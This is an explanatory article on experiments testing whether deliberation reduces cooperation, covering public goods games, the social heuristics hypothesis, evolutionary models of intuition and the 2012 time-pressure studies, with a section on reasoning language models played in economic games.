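# Does deliberation reduce cooperation in people and in reasoning language models?

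## How do researchers measure cooperation and deliberation?

People who cooperate often give something up to benefit others. A passenger who pays a bus fare that nobody will check, for example, helps keep the buses running but goes home with less money. Economists and psychologists study such choices with small games played for real money, and since 2012 many have used these games to test whether people cooperate more or less when they think first. That year, the psychologist David Rand and two colleagues argued that people's first impulse is usually to cooperate and that thinking works against it, a claim other researchers have disputed ever since. Researchers have recently begun asking the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because many of these models now write out long reasoning before they answer.

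To test whether deliberation reduces cooperation, researchers need a choice in which cooperating clearly means giving something up, and a way to change how much people or models think before they choose.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and privately decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which four players start with $4 each and the pool doubles. Twenty-one laboratories ran it to repeat one of the 2012 experiments.

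Each dollar contributed to this pool is doubled and split equally among the four players, so each gets 50 cents. The contributor loses 50 cents, the other three gain $1.50 in total, and the group gains a dollar. If all four players contribute their full $4, the $16 pool becomes $32 and each ends with $8. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the $12 pool becomes $24 and each player receives $6. The fourth also keeps the original $4 and ends with $10. Taking a share of the pool while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding. The instructions to participants included these calculations and the statement that "you personally lose money on contributing".

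The same arithmetic covers the other cases in which each player gives all or nothing:

| Other players who give their $4 | Earnings from giving $4 | Earnings from keeping $4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $4 |
| One | $4 | $6 |
| Two | $6 | $8 |
| Three | $8 | $10 |

Keeping the money pays a player $2 more than giving it, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. Yet if all four players keep their money, they end with $4 each, when they could have had $8 each by giving it. In a social dilemma like this one, each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone is better off if everyone cooperates. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, gives the overgrazing of common pastures and the world's carbon dioxide emissions as examples outside the laboratory.

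The dilemma depends on the multiplier. A player who starts with a sum *e* and contributes *g* earns *e* − *g* + *mG*/*n*, where *G* is the group's total contribution, *m* is the multiplier and *n* is the number of players. Each unit contributed costs the player 1 and returns *m*/*n* to them. The group gains from a contribution only if *m* is greater than 1, and the contributor loses by it only if *m* is less than *n*. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) therefore put the multiplier between those two values in *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers.

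Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, had some groups of four play with a doubled pool and others with a pool multiplied by six. Because six is larger than the group size, each cent a player gives to the sixfold pool returns a cent and a half to that player. Giving everything is then best for both the individual and the group, so there is no dilemma, and the sixfold game can serve as a control. If thinking lowers contributions because people notice what earns them more, it should not lower them in this game. If it lowers them for some other reason, perhaps because people who think for longer avoid extreme answers, it should lower them here too.

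Researchers measure cooperation by what players contribute, but they don't always use the same scale. Bouwmeester and colleagues let players give any amount from nothing to $4 and recorded it as a percentage of the maximum. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models either give all of 100 points or keep them all, and counted the share of 100 runs in which a model gave. A figure of 50 per cent could therefore mean that everyone gave half in the human experiment, but in the model experiment it can only mean that the model gave all its points in half the runs.

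### Other games

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In an example from Thielmann and colleagues, each player earns 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the other player earns 1.

In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with a recipient, who must accept the split. The recipient gains exactly what the giver gives up, so the game measures generosity that does not increase the pair's total payoff.

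In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so the smallest offer a responder will accept shows how much they would give up rather than accept an unfair split.

In experiments with costly punishment, a player who has seen someone break a norm of fairness or cooperation can pay, in a separate step, to reduce that person's earnings. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) describes one experiment in which each dollar spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings by $2.50.

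Li and Shirado adapted all of these for language models. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can either keep them or give them all to the partner, who receives double. If both players give, each ends with 200 points. If both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the keeper with 300. They also distinguished two kinds of punishment. In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing. In third-party punishment, the model has lost nothing, but one player has taken 30 points from another, who loses 50 as a result. In both cases, the model can give up some of its own points to remove 30 from the offender.

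### Why strangers play only once

People who help a neighbour may expect help in return or hope that others will hear of it, which makes it hard to tell whether they would cooperate at a real loss. Fehr and Henrich explain how experimenters remove these motives. Players play for real money, never learn who their partners are, and do not meet the same partners again in a later round. Some experiments hide individual choices even from the experimenter, who sees only the totals.

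Suppose that two people play a prisoner's dilemma in which player A moves first and cooperates. Player B, who knows this, can now earn 7 by defecting or 5 by cooperating. If the two will never meet again and nobody will find out what B did, B cannot recover the 2 units lost by cooperating. If B cooperates anyway, B gives up 2 units to reward A's cooperation. Fehr and Henrich call this disposition strong reciprocity, a willingness to make a sacrifice to return cooperation or to punish its absence, without expecting any gain now or later.

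For the same reason, the 21 laboratories normally tested at least 12 people together, so that nobody could tell which three others in the room were in their group, and told them that the interaction ended after one decision. Real money matters too. Thielmann and colleagues point out that anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but being generous in a game with real stakes costs money.

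Experimenters can't read motives directly from these measures. In a public goods game, players choose without knowing what the others will do, so a strong reciprocator who expects the rest to free-ride may well keep the money and look selfish. A player who misreads the rules and thinks that giving pays will look generous. Experimenters therefore ask players which contribution earns the most for the group and which earns the most for the individual player. Rand and Kraft-Todd asked these questions after the decision because answering them beforehand might start people deliberating.

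The games for language models are less strict on this point. Li and Shirado did not tell the models whether a game would last one round or several, because players who know that a round is the last may change their behaviour for that reason alone. Cooperating may therefore be a sensible way to gain more in later rounds, a possibility the human experiments were designed to exclude. The points also can't be exchanged for anything, so the argument for real stakes has no obvious counterpart for models.

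### Intuition and deliberation

According to dual-process theories in psychology, people make decisions in two broad ways. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, describe intuition as fast, automatic and low-effort, and deliberation, which they call reflection, as slow, controlled and effortful. Many writers call these System 1 and System 2.

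A common example is a puzzle that asks how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The answer is five pence, but ten pence comes to mind first. If the ball cost ten pence, the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. In the standard dual-process account, the first answer comes from intuition, and deliberation may then correct it.

Researchers don't yet know whether people in social dilemmas are selfish at first and cooperate only through self-control, or lean towards cooperation at first and become selfish after deliberating. The bat-and-ball puzzle is a poor guide to this question because it has a right answer, while the public goods game does not. Someone who understands the game's payoffs perfectly may still want to give, so the size of a contribution cannot show whether a player deliberated. Researchers who want to know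 whether a technique changes people's thinking therefore have to test it on a different task. Isler and Yilmaz used five puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball puzzle, each with a tempting wrong answer.

Dual-process theory has critics. De Neys (2021) argues in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* that there is not yet good evidence to settle whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. Cooperation experiments don't depend on the answer, because they assume only that people can deliberate more or less. A later objection is more relevant to them. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) criticises assigning each type of response to one process, as if fast thinking could never produce the responses assigned to deliberation. If people can make both selfish and generous choices quickly, then comparing fast and slow decisions measures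 a difference in averages, and it would be a mistake to call either choice *the* intuitive one.

### How experimenters change the amount of thinking

The most familiar method is a time limit. Bouwmeester and colleagues randomly assigned participants to time pressure or time delay. Participants read the rules of the game first, then learned of their constraint on the decision screen. Those under time pressure had to choose in less than 10 seconds while a timer counted down, and those under time delay had to think for at least 10 seconds while a timer counted up. Rand and Kraft-Todd explain that the constraint should not appear before the decision screen, because people who knew of it earlier could deliberate in advance.

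Researchers use time pressure to limit deliberation and a delay to allow more of it. Neither guarantees the intended effect, since a participant may spend a ten-second delay thinking about something else. Participants could also miss the time limits, and the computer still recorded their choices, which became important when researchers analysed the data. In their own tests, Isler and Yilmaz blocked answers until the delay had passed, which solved this problem in the delay condition but not under time pressure. They also note that many studies lack a control group with no time limit. Without one, a difference between the two conditions could come from either the time pressure or the delay.

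In cognitive load studies, people can take as long as they like to decide, but they have to do a second task at the same time, such as remembering a string of letters and digits or sorting musical tones. Isler and Yilmaz showed participants a pattern of dots in a grid for up to five seconds before each question and asked them to pick it out afterwards. Participants at home could have photographed the screen, so the pattern stayed visible only while they held down two keys at opposite ends of the keyboard.

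Depletion is meant to reduce the same mental capacity before the game starts. Participants first do a tiring task that demands self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They then play the game, supposedly with less capacity left for deliberation.

Researchers also use recall tasks and instructions to change people's attitude to thinking. In a recall task, participants write a paragraph of about eight sentences about a time when either their first instinct or careful reasoning led to a good outcome. With an instruction prompt, the experimenter tells them to rely on emotion rather than reason, or the reverse. This method is cheap and easy to run online, but researchers have to assume that emotion can stand in for intuition. Participants can also guess fairly easily what the experimenter is looking for, and may go along with the request without thinking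 any differently.

Isler and Yilmaz describe two further techniques that closely resemble methods used in research on language models. In one, experimenters ask people to write down their reasons for each answer. In the other, they collect a quick first answer, show it to the participant again, and invite a revision after more thought.

### Deliberation in a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token based on all the text so far, then adds one. A model instructed only to choose between two options answers immediately, while a model instructed to reason first writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Its final choice can build on that reasoning because each new token depends on all the earlier text.

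Li and Shirado directly varied how much OpenAI's GPT-4o deliberates. They had it fill in a list with a set number of reasoning steps and then a conclusion, and repeated the request whenever it gave the wrong number of steps. They treat the number of steps as a measure of how much the model deliberates, and make no claim about how well it does so. In another condition, called reflection, they put the model's first answer back into the conversation and asked for a revised one.

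A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked, because its developers have trained it to, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, typically in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the final answer. Correct answers are rewarded, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to them. Nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. Checking a sum or going back after a mistake becomes more common because it tends to come before right answers, and the chains of thought often grow longer as training goes on.

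To test how reasoning affects cooperation, Li and Shirado paired reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same company, such as OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. They assume that the models in each pair have similar training data and designs. That is plausible, but o1 also received training that GPT-4o did not, and a difference between them could come from that training as much as from the reasoning before a particular answer.

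Some models let the user switch reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison because the same trained model plays the game in both conditions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a setting called extended thinking, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B has a similar one.

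## Why would intuition favour cooperation?

### A habit carried over from daily life

Most people deal with the same colleagues, neighbours and shopkeepers again and again. Someone who cheats them can expect less help in future, a bad reputation and perhaps punishment. Cooperation therefore usually benefits even people who care only about themselves. Rand and his colleagues built the social heuristics hypothesis on this observation. A social heuristic is a rule of thumb for dealing with other people.

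Rand and Kraft-Todd hypothesise that people adopt strategies that work in daily life, and that these become automatic. In an unfamiliar situation, such as an anonymous laboratory game, their first response is to do what usually works, which is to cooperate. But the game is one-shot (played only once, with strangers), and people who stop to think can notice this and keep their money. Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, write that intuition favours the choice with the better payoff in the long run, while deliberation favours the one with the better payoff in the case at hand.

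The hypothesis allows for different intuitions in different people. Those who live among free-riders learn that cooperating leaves them worse off, and they acquire a selfish habit. In a one-shot social dilemma, deliberation favours keeping the money for all people, whatever their habit, because keeping it earns more regardless of what the others do. More thought should therefore reduce giving among people with a cooperative habit and make no difference to people with a selfish one.

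This makes the hypothesis easier to refute with some results than with others. If thinking makes no difference, a defender can suppose that the participants lacked cooperative habits, but no such supposition can explain why thinking would reliably increase giving. In *Less cognitive conflict does not imply choice of the default option*, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2015) disputed how the psychologists Kieslich and Hilbig had interpreted an experiment on inner conflict. Kieslich and Hilbig then defended the hypothesis, partly on the grounds that it is a simple theory that rules out some plausible results in advance.

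### Bear and Rand's model

Even if people usually benefit from cooperating, it isn't obvious why they should rely on a habit when they could check each situation. Adam Bear and David Rand's *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016) offers an answer using a mathematical model of evolution. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates that model in full and extends it.

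Simulated agents meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperating agent loses *c* to give its partner a larger benefit *b*. The game is repeated with probability *p* and one-shot with probability 1 − *p*. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) describes the repeated game as endless, and cooperating in it means playing tit-for-tat, where an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector loses *c* once and then stops cooperating. Averaged over endless rounds, both that loss and the defector's gain shrink to zero.

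If *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, an agent earns the following:

| Choices | One-shot game | Repeated game (average per round) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | −1 | 0 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1 more in the one-shot game. In the repeated game, an agent with a cooperative partner does better to cooperate.

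An agent can tell which game it is in only by deliberating, which reduces its payoff. If it relies on intuition, it makes the same choice in both games. The loss from deliberating varies at random from one encounter to the next, with every value between zero and a maximum *d* equally likely. It represents the time and attention that thinking takes away from other things, which matter more on some occasions than on others. Each agent also has a threshold *T*, the largest loss at which it will still deliberate. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common over time. Bear and colleagues note that this process can represent either genetic inheritance or people copying those who do well.

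An agent with a cooperative habit gains nothing by deliberating in a repeated game, because it would have cooperated anyway. In a one-shot game, deliberating lets it defect and save *c*. The agent has to choose whether to deliberate before it knows which game it is in, so its expected saving is *c* multiplied by the chance that the game is one-shot, or *c*(1 − *p*). It should deliberate when the payoff it gives up to do so is below that amount and follow its habit when it is above, so the best threshold is *T* = *c*(1 − *p*). The benefit *b* does not affect the threshold, because what an agent receives depends on its partner's choice.

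Suppose that 60 per cent of games are repeated and that deliberating lowers the agent's payoff by an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Before that reduction, deliberating saves the agent 0.4 on average, so it deliberates only when the reduction is below 0.4, in 40 per cent of encounters. It cooperates in every repeated game and, because it often doesn't deliberate, in 60 per cent of one-shot games too. Among others with the same strategy, it earns 1.8 per encounter from repeated games and 0.72 from one-shot games, and loses 0.08 to deliberation, for a total of 2.44. An agent in the same population would earn less if it never deliberated (2.36) or always deliberated (2.26).

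In a one-shot game, all these agents would cooperate if an experimenter could make them rely on intuition, and none would if they were made to deliberate. Researchers who run experiments on people look for a much smaller difference in the same direction.

The threshold also falls as repeated games become more common, because agents have less to gain by checking. Bear and Rand apply this reasoning to workplaces in *When Deliberation Isn’t Smart*. They argue that well-designed policies can build cooperative habits in staff, who will then sometimes cooperate even against their own interest.

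### Why habitual defection wins when repetition is rare

A cooperative habit can last only if its gains in repeated games exceed its losses in one-shot games. Suppose an agent cooperates without checking whether the game is repeated, and its partner has the same habit. Compared with defecting, the agent gains *b* − *c* in a repeated game and loses *c* in a one-shot game. If a share *p* of games are repeated, its average gain is *p*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *pb* − *c*. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/*b*, or 0.25 in the example.

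A habitual defector could, conversely, use deliberation to recognise repeated games and cooperate in them. But this helps only if the partner also cooperates, and a partner who is also a habitual defector does so only after deliberating. If the partner's threshold is *T*′, the partner deliberates with probability *T*′/*d*, and the agent's expected gain from deliberating is *p*(*b* − *c*)*T*′/*d*. When a fifth of games are repeated, this gain is 0.6*T*′. An agent facing a threshold of 0.5 should therefore set its own no higher than 0.3, an agent facing 0.3 should set its own no higher than 0.18, and so on down to zero. Bear and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and it leaves a population of agents that always defect and never deliberate.

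A population of defectors can resist newcomers however common repeated games are, because a lone cooperator gets nothing back from defectors. So when *p* is above 0.25, either strategy can persist once everyone has it. To find which one natural selection favours, Bear and colleagues compare what the two strategies earn in a population split evenly between them. In the example, the cooperative strategy earns more when *p*² + 3*p* − 1 > 0, which is true once *p* passes 0.3028. At that point the favoured strategy changes abruptly from never deliberating to deliberating in almost 70 per cent of encounters.

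| Share of games that are repeated | Favoured habit | Encounters in which the agent deliberates | One-shot games in which it cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Defect | None | None |
| 40% | Cooperate | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | Cooperate | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | Cooperate | 20% | 80% |

### Changing the assumptions

Bear and colleagues allowed for the fact that real deliberation is fallible and real intuition can pick up clues about a situation. If deliberating agents identify the game correctly 90 per cent of the time, they will sometimes defect in a repeated game by mistake and lose 3, while correctly defecting in a one-shot game saves only 1. Once three quarters of games are repeated, the expected loss equals the expected saving, and agents with a cooperative habit stop deliberating. The size of the benefit now matters too, because a mistaken defection loses more when cooperation is worth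 more. Agents therefore deliberate less and cooperate more in one-shot games as the benefit grows.

When intuition can partly distinguish one-shot games from repeated ones, evolution may favour agents that follow its cues. These agents sometimes defect because they mistake a repeated game for a one-shot game, and deliberation can correct the mistake. Bear and colleagues give the example of people who use accent or skin colour to judge who is likely to return a favour. On reflection, they may realise that an outsider would make a good long-term partner. Deliberation increases cooperation in these cases, but it still reduces cooperation in one-shot games.

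In the original model, any agent can meet any other. Mosleh and Rand placed agents in networks where they play only with their neighbours. Agents with few neighbours tend to be surrounded by others with the same strategy, so cooperators often meet cooperators, and a cooperative habit succeeds at lower levels of repetition. If agents have fewer neighbours than *b*/*c*, which is 4 in the example, cooperation succeeds even when every game is one-shot. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) confirms the switch from habitual defection to habitual cooperation, but in its model, where agents learn by repeating what has worked for them, having fewer neighbours makes the cooperative strategy less successful.

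A more serious challenge concerns how much agents give up to deliberate. Bear and Rand concluded that "evolution never favors strategies for which deliberation increases cooperation". Jagau and van Veelen dispute this in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017). In an earlier talk, listed in the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), Jagau traced the difference to the assumption that all amounts are equally likely, and considered hump-shaped distributions, in which most amounts lie near the middle.

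Suppose that the effort of deliberating nearly always takes about 0.3 off an agent's payoff and that a fifth of games are repeated. An agent whose partner nearly always deliberates can expect to gain about 0.6 by deliberating too, twice what it gives up, so neither has reason to start deliberating less. On the rare occasions when the effort would take off too much, they act on intuition, which favours defecting because so few games are repeated. They cooperate only after deliberating.

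Mosleh and Rand accept that this strategy can arise under other distributions of the effort needed to deliberate. But agents using it deliberate in order to cooperate in repeated games, and they defect in one-shot games whether they deliberate or not. Bear and Rand's general conclusion therefore depends on a convenient assumption about how that effort is distributed, while the narrower claim, that deliberation does not increase giving in a one-shot dilemma, still holds under those other distributions.

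### Where the effect should disappear

Rand and Kraft-Todd derive three predictions from the hypothesis, and they and others later tested them. Thinking should have little effect on cooperation among people who have often played economic games, because they have had the chance to learn that the habits of daily life don't pay there. It should also have little effect among people who cannot trust those around them, because they have no cooperative habit to overrule. The effect should therefore be strongest among people who are both trusting and new to such games.

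The remaining prediction is that thinking should not reduce giving when giving earns a player more than keeping the money, as in the public goods game where the pool is multiplied by six. The same should hold in repeated games, where cooperating can earn players more in the long run.

Evans and Rand add that superficial features of a one-shot game should not change the direction of deliberation's effect. Describing the game as a competition, or pairing people with members of a rival group, does not change which choice earns a player more, so deliberation should still favour defection. They also expect people to differ where society rewards them unequally for the same behaviour. For example, people generally expect more altruism from women than from men, so women may have more reason to develop a habit of giving without return.

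These predictions make the hypothesis more informative than a general claim that people are naturally nice. They also make a small average effect hard to interpret, because a sample may include many people for whom the hypothesis predicts no change.

### Self-control and strong reciprocity

According to the self-control account, the hypothesis is backwards, because people feel a selfish impulse first and need deliberation to resist it. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game* compares overriding an impulse to choosing an apple over cake to keep to a diet. Someone who is tired, hurried or distracted is more likely to choose the cake and, on this view, to keep the money.

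Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, point out that "intuition" means different things in the two accounts. In the social heuristics hypothesis, it refers to habits learned from past dealings with others, while in the self-control account it refers to gut impulses to protect oneself. Rand and his colleagues expect people who have deliberated to pursue their own payoff, whereas defenders of the self-control account expect many of them to prefer cooperating.

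Strong reciprocity explains why people might cooperate at a cost to themselves if they expect others to do the same. Strong reciprocators may dislike inequality or care about the group's total earnings, but above all they want to respond in kind to what they think others intend. Isler and colleagues contrast this with weak reciprocity, in which people cooperate because it serves their long-term interests. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, people cooperate in one-shot interactions because they carry over a habit from weak reciprocity, but strong reciprocators would cooperate there without such a habit or a mistake.

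Strong reciprocity concerns people's preferences, not the speed of their responses, so it does not by itself predict the effect of time pressure. Combined with the self-control account, it predicts that deliberation increases giving, at least among people who expect others to give. People's expectations could also change as they think. Bear and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this possibility, and that such changes could lead deliberation to increase cooperation.

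Each account may be right about a different situation. Isler and colleagues distinguish between giving to a common pool and not taking from one. In one game, each of four players has 10 tokens and can contribute them to the pool. In the other, the pool already holds 40 tokens and each player can withdraw up to 10. The payoffs are the same, but cooperating in the second game requires restraint, so selfish impulses may matter more there. Isler and colleagues propose that strong reciprocity explains most cooperation in both games, while people's intuitions depend on the setting.

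*Rethinking spontaneous giving* offers another way to combine the accounts, based on how much people are able to think. Recognising that a strange game resembles a familiar situation takes some effort. People under extreme time pressure may not notice the resemblance, and may respond selfishly. With a little more time they may notice it and apply a cooperative habit, and with more time still they may realise that the habit doesn't benefit them in this game. Giving would then rise at first and fall later, so an experimenter who compared only two time limits could find that extra time either increases or reduces giving.

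### Can the model account for altruism?

In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Kristian Myrseth and Conny Wollbrant object that Bear and Rand's model excludes altruists from the start. They argue that an agent that wanted to help its partner for the partner's sake would cooperate in a repeated game, as a selfish agent would. It would also cooperate in a one-shot game, even after deliberating, so altruists would earn less than agents that sometimes defected and would die out over the generations.

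Yet Myrseth and Wollbrant think that altruists make up a large share of real human populations. They cite research on strong reciprocity, sympathy, and the satisfaction people get from giving, including evidence that reward-related areas of the brain are more active when people choose to donate to charity. They argue that a useful model of human cooperation must have at least one stable outcome in which altruists survive.

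Qirko's *The role of culture in evolutionary theories of human cooperation* describes a wider dispute along the same lines. Some researchers think standard mechanisms such as reciprocity can explain all human cooperation, even if one-shot generosity is a misfiring of evolved psychology in unfamiliar surroundings. Others think genuine altruism exists and that explaining it requires competition between groups and cultural evolution. Their critics reply that the evidence for genuine altruism relies too heavily on experiments that remove social context.

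Bear and Rand replied to Myrseth and Wollbrant that their own model is consistent with altruism and helps to explain how it evolved. One can defend this reply by distinguishing why a trait spread from what motivates the people who have it. Sympathy may have spread because helping others usually benefits the helper, but a sympathetic person need not be thinking about future rewards.

That defence covers people who give without checking whether the game is one-shot, but not those who understand that it is, think carefully and still prefer to give. Bear and Rand's deliberating agents never do this, because selection in the model rewards only material payoffs. The prediction that deliberation cannot increase one-shot giving therefore depends on an assumption about what people want, which the model cannot establish.

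## What did the original time-pressure experiments find?

The evidence for intuitive cooperation began with *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), in which David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies. In four of them, they randomly assigned players to conditions meant to encourage or discourage thinking. In the other six, players took as long as they liked, and the researchers compared those who decided quickly with those who decided slowly. These groups may differ in other ways, so only the studies with random assignment can show that thinking itself changes how much people give.

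| Study | Players | Comparison | Who cooperated more | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 online | Fast and slow deciders | Fast deciders | No |
| 2–5 | Students in older laboratory games | Fast and slow deciders | Fast deciders | No |
| 6 | 680 online | Time pressure and time delay | Players under time pressure | Yes |
| 7 | 211 students | Time pressure and time delay, at ten times the stakes | Players under time pressure | Yes |
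| 8 | 343 | Writing prompts favouring intuition or reflection | Players given intuition prompts | Yes |
| 9 | 256 | Writing prompts, by experience of economic games | Players given intuition prompts, if inexperienced | Prompts only |
| 10 | 341 | Fast and slow deciders, by trust in people they deal with | Fast deciders, if trusting | No |

### Fast and slow deciders

For the first study, the researchers recruited 212 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Each person played one public goods game in a group of four, choosing how much of 40 cents to keep and how much to contribute to a pool that would be doubled. There was no time limit, but the computer recorded how long each decision took, and people who decided faster contributed more.

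This result might have been specific to one game or to people playing at home for very small sums. Rand and his colleagues therefore went back to their own published laboratory experiments, where the software had recorded decision times that nobody had analysed. Students had played prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Many of the games lasted several rounds, and some let players punish or reward each other. The researchers used only the first round, before players could react to what their partners had done, and again found that faster players cooperated more.

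Some people, however, took a long time and still chose generously. Rand said in National Geographic's *Quick intuitive decisions foster more charity and cooperation than slow calculated ones* that his team could not find traits that set them apart. Strong reciprocators who expected others to give might behave this way.

These studies don't show why faster decisions are associated with more giving. People who are sure of what they want may decide quickly even without relying on intuition, and Rand and Kraft-Todd later accepted that a fast response is poor evidence that a decision was intuitive.

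### Putting people under time pressure

In the sixth study, 680 online players had the same 40 cents and the same doubled pool, but this time the researchers told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to think for longer than that. Players under time pressure gave more than those who had to wait.

The researchers also compared both conditions with the first study, whose players had no time limit. Time pressure seemed to raise giving and the delay seemed to lower it. This comparison partly makes up for the lack of a control group, which Isler and Yilmaz criticise in many such studies. But the researchers had recruited the first study's players separately, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between pressure and delay.

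Study 7 repeated the experiment with 211 college students in a laboratory. Students under time pressure again gave more. Each had $4 instead of 40 cents, so the result was harder to dismiss as people giving away a trivial amount without thinking. The 21 laboratories later repeated this experiment.

The researchers also used Study 7 to test whether time pressure might increase contributions by making players more optimistic about their partners, since many people give more when they expect others to give. The students predicted what the rest of their group would contribute, and their predictions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Rand and his colleagues concluded that hurried players were more willing to give but not more optimistic about their partners. However, players made their predictions after choosing and without time pressure, so the predictions may not reflect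 what they assumed in the few seconds before they chose.

In both experiments, the researchers excluded players who missed the time limit from their main comparison. Rand's group later stopped doing this because it can undo the benefit of random assignment.

### Writing about intuition

Time pressure can affect people in ways that have nothing to do with intuition. A hurried player may feel stressed or press the wrong button. So in Study 8, the researchers removed the time pressure and had 343 people write a paragraph about their own lives before playing the game.

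Some participants wrote about a time when intuition had worked well for them or careful reasoning had worked badly. Others wrote about a time when careful reasoning had worked well or intuition had worked badly. Those who wrote in favour of intuition contributed more than those who wrote in favour of reflection. Both groups included good and bad memories, so a difference in mood is unlikely to explain the result.

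Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, the prompts caused the difference in giving, but they may not have done so by making people think less. Someone who has just described a good hunch may deliberate as much as anyone else and simply put more weight on a generous first impulse. The participants could also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. A time limit has different weaknesses, so the two methods together make a better case than either would alone.

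### Experience and trust

The social heuristics hypothesis predicts a weaker effect among people who know economic games well or cannot trust those around them. Rand and his colleagues tested the first prediction in Study 9 by giving the writing prompts to 256 people and asking about their experience of such games. The intuition prompts increased giving only among those with no experience. To test the second prediction, in Study 10 they asked 341 people how far they could trust the people they dealt with in daily life. The median answer was 7 on a 10-point scale. Trusting players who decided faster gave more, but speed made no difference among distrustful players.

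Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that experience or trust causes the difference. People who have taken part in many experiments may be older, poorer or more calculating than newcomers. Study 10 is even weaker evidence because the researchers controlled neither the players' trust nor their speed.

A better test would give people the habits, and Peysakhovich and Rand did something close to this in *Habits of Virtue* (2013). They had people play either long repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which cooperation is profitable, or short ones, in which it is not, and then gave everyone one-shot games. Rand and Kraft-Todd report that the earlier games changed behavior in the later ones only among people who tended to rely on rules of thumb rather than deliberate. A habit formed in the laboratory can therefore carry over to a situation where it is no longer profitable, as the hypothesis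 requires, although habits acquired in an hour may work differently from lifelong ones.

Drawing on the 2012 studies, Rand told National Geographic that "fact-based rational pitches may be less effective than more emotional appeals" for getting people to cooperate. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* similarly warns that urging people to be as rational as possible may make them more selfish. None of the ten studies tested either kind of appeal. A charity's argument gives people reasons to donate, but a player who has to wait 10 seconds receives no argument and may spend the time working out the payoffs.

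### Two years of experiments

*Social Heuristics Shape Intuitive Cooperation* (Rand, Peysakhovich and colleagues, 2014) pooled every cooperation experiment with time pressure that the group had run over two years, a total of 15 studies and 6,910 decisions. Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to overstate it. Including all of the group's experiments protected the pooled average against that bias, but not against any flaw the experiments shared.

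On average, time pressure increased cooperation. In public goods games, it raised contributions by 7.22 per cent of the money each player could contribute, which is about 3 cents out of 40 or 29 cents out of $4. The effect varied a good deal between studies.

Some of that variation was a change over time. In the experiments on Mechanical Turk, people under time pressure gave less and less over the two years. During the same period, economic games became common on the site and many users played them repeatedly. Rand and his colleagues inferred that players had learned to distrust their cooperative habits. But the trend is a correlation, and other things about the site's users may have changed.

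The group therefore ran another experiment comparing newcomers with experienced players at a single point in time. Time pressure increased giving among newcomers and made no difference among experienced players. A general change in the site's users cannot explain this gap, although the researchers still had not assigned experience at random.

In 2014, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, who later helped lead the 21-laboratory replication, found no effect of time pressure even among participants who all said they were new to such games. Rand and Kraft-Todd replied that participants knew only newcomers could take part, which gave experienced players a reason to lie. They may be right, but by then the hypothesis depended heavily on participants' answers about their own experience, which could be false.

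### When giving pays

Rand and Kraft-Todd tested experience and trust together, and added the game that multiplied contributions by six, so that players earned the most by giving everything. They recruited 963 Americans through Mechanical Turk and did not exclude those who missed the time limit. Almost a third of the players misunderstood which choice was best for the group or for themselves, and the main analysis excludes them, leaving 687.

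In the ordinary game with the doubled pool, time pressure had no significant effect overall; hurried players gave about 1.5 cents less out of 40. But among people who had never played such games and whose trust in others was above the median, time pressure raised contributions by 11.7 cents. This was 29 per cent of the money they had, and four times the average effect in the pooled data.

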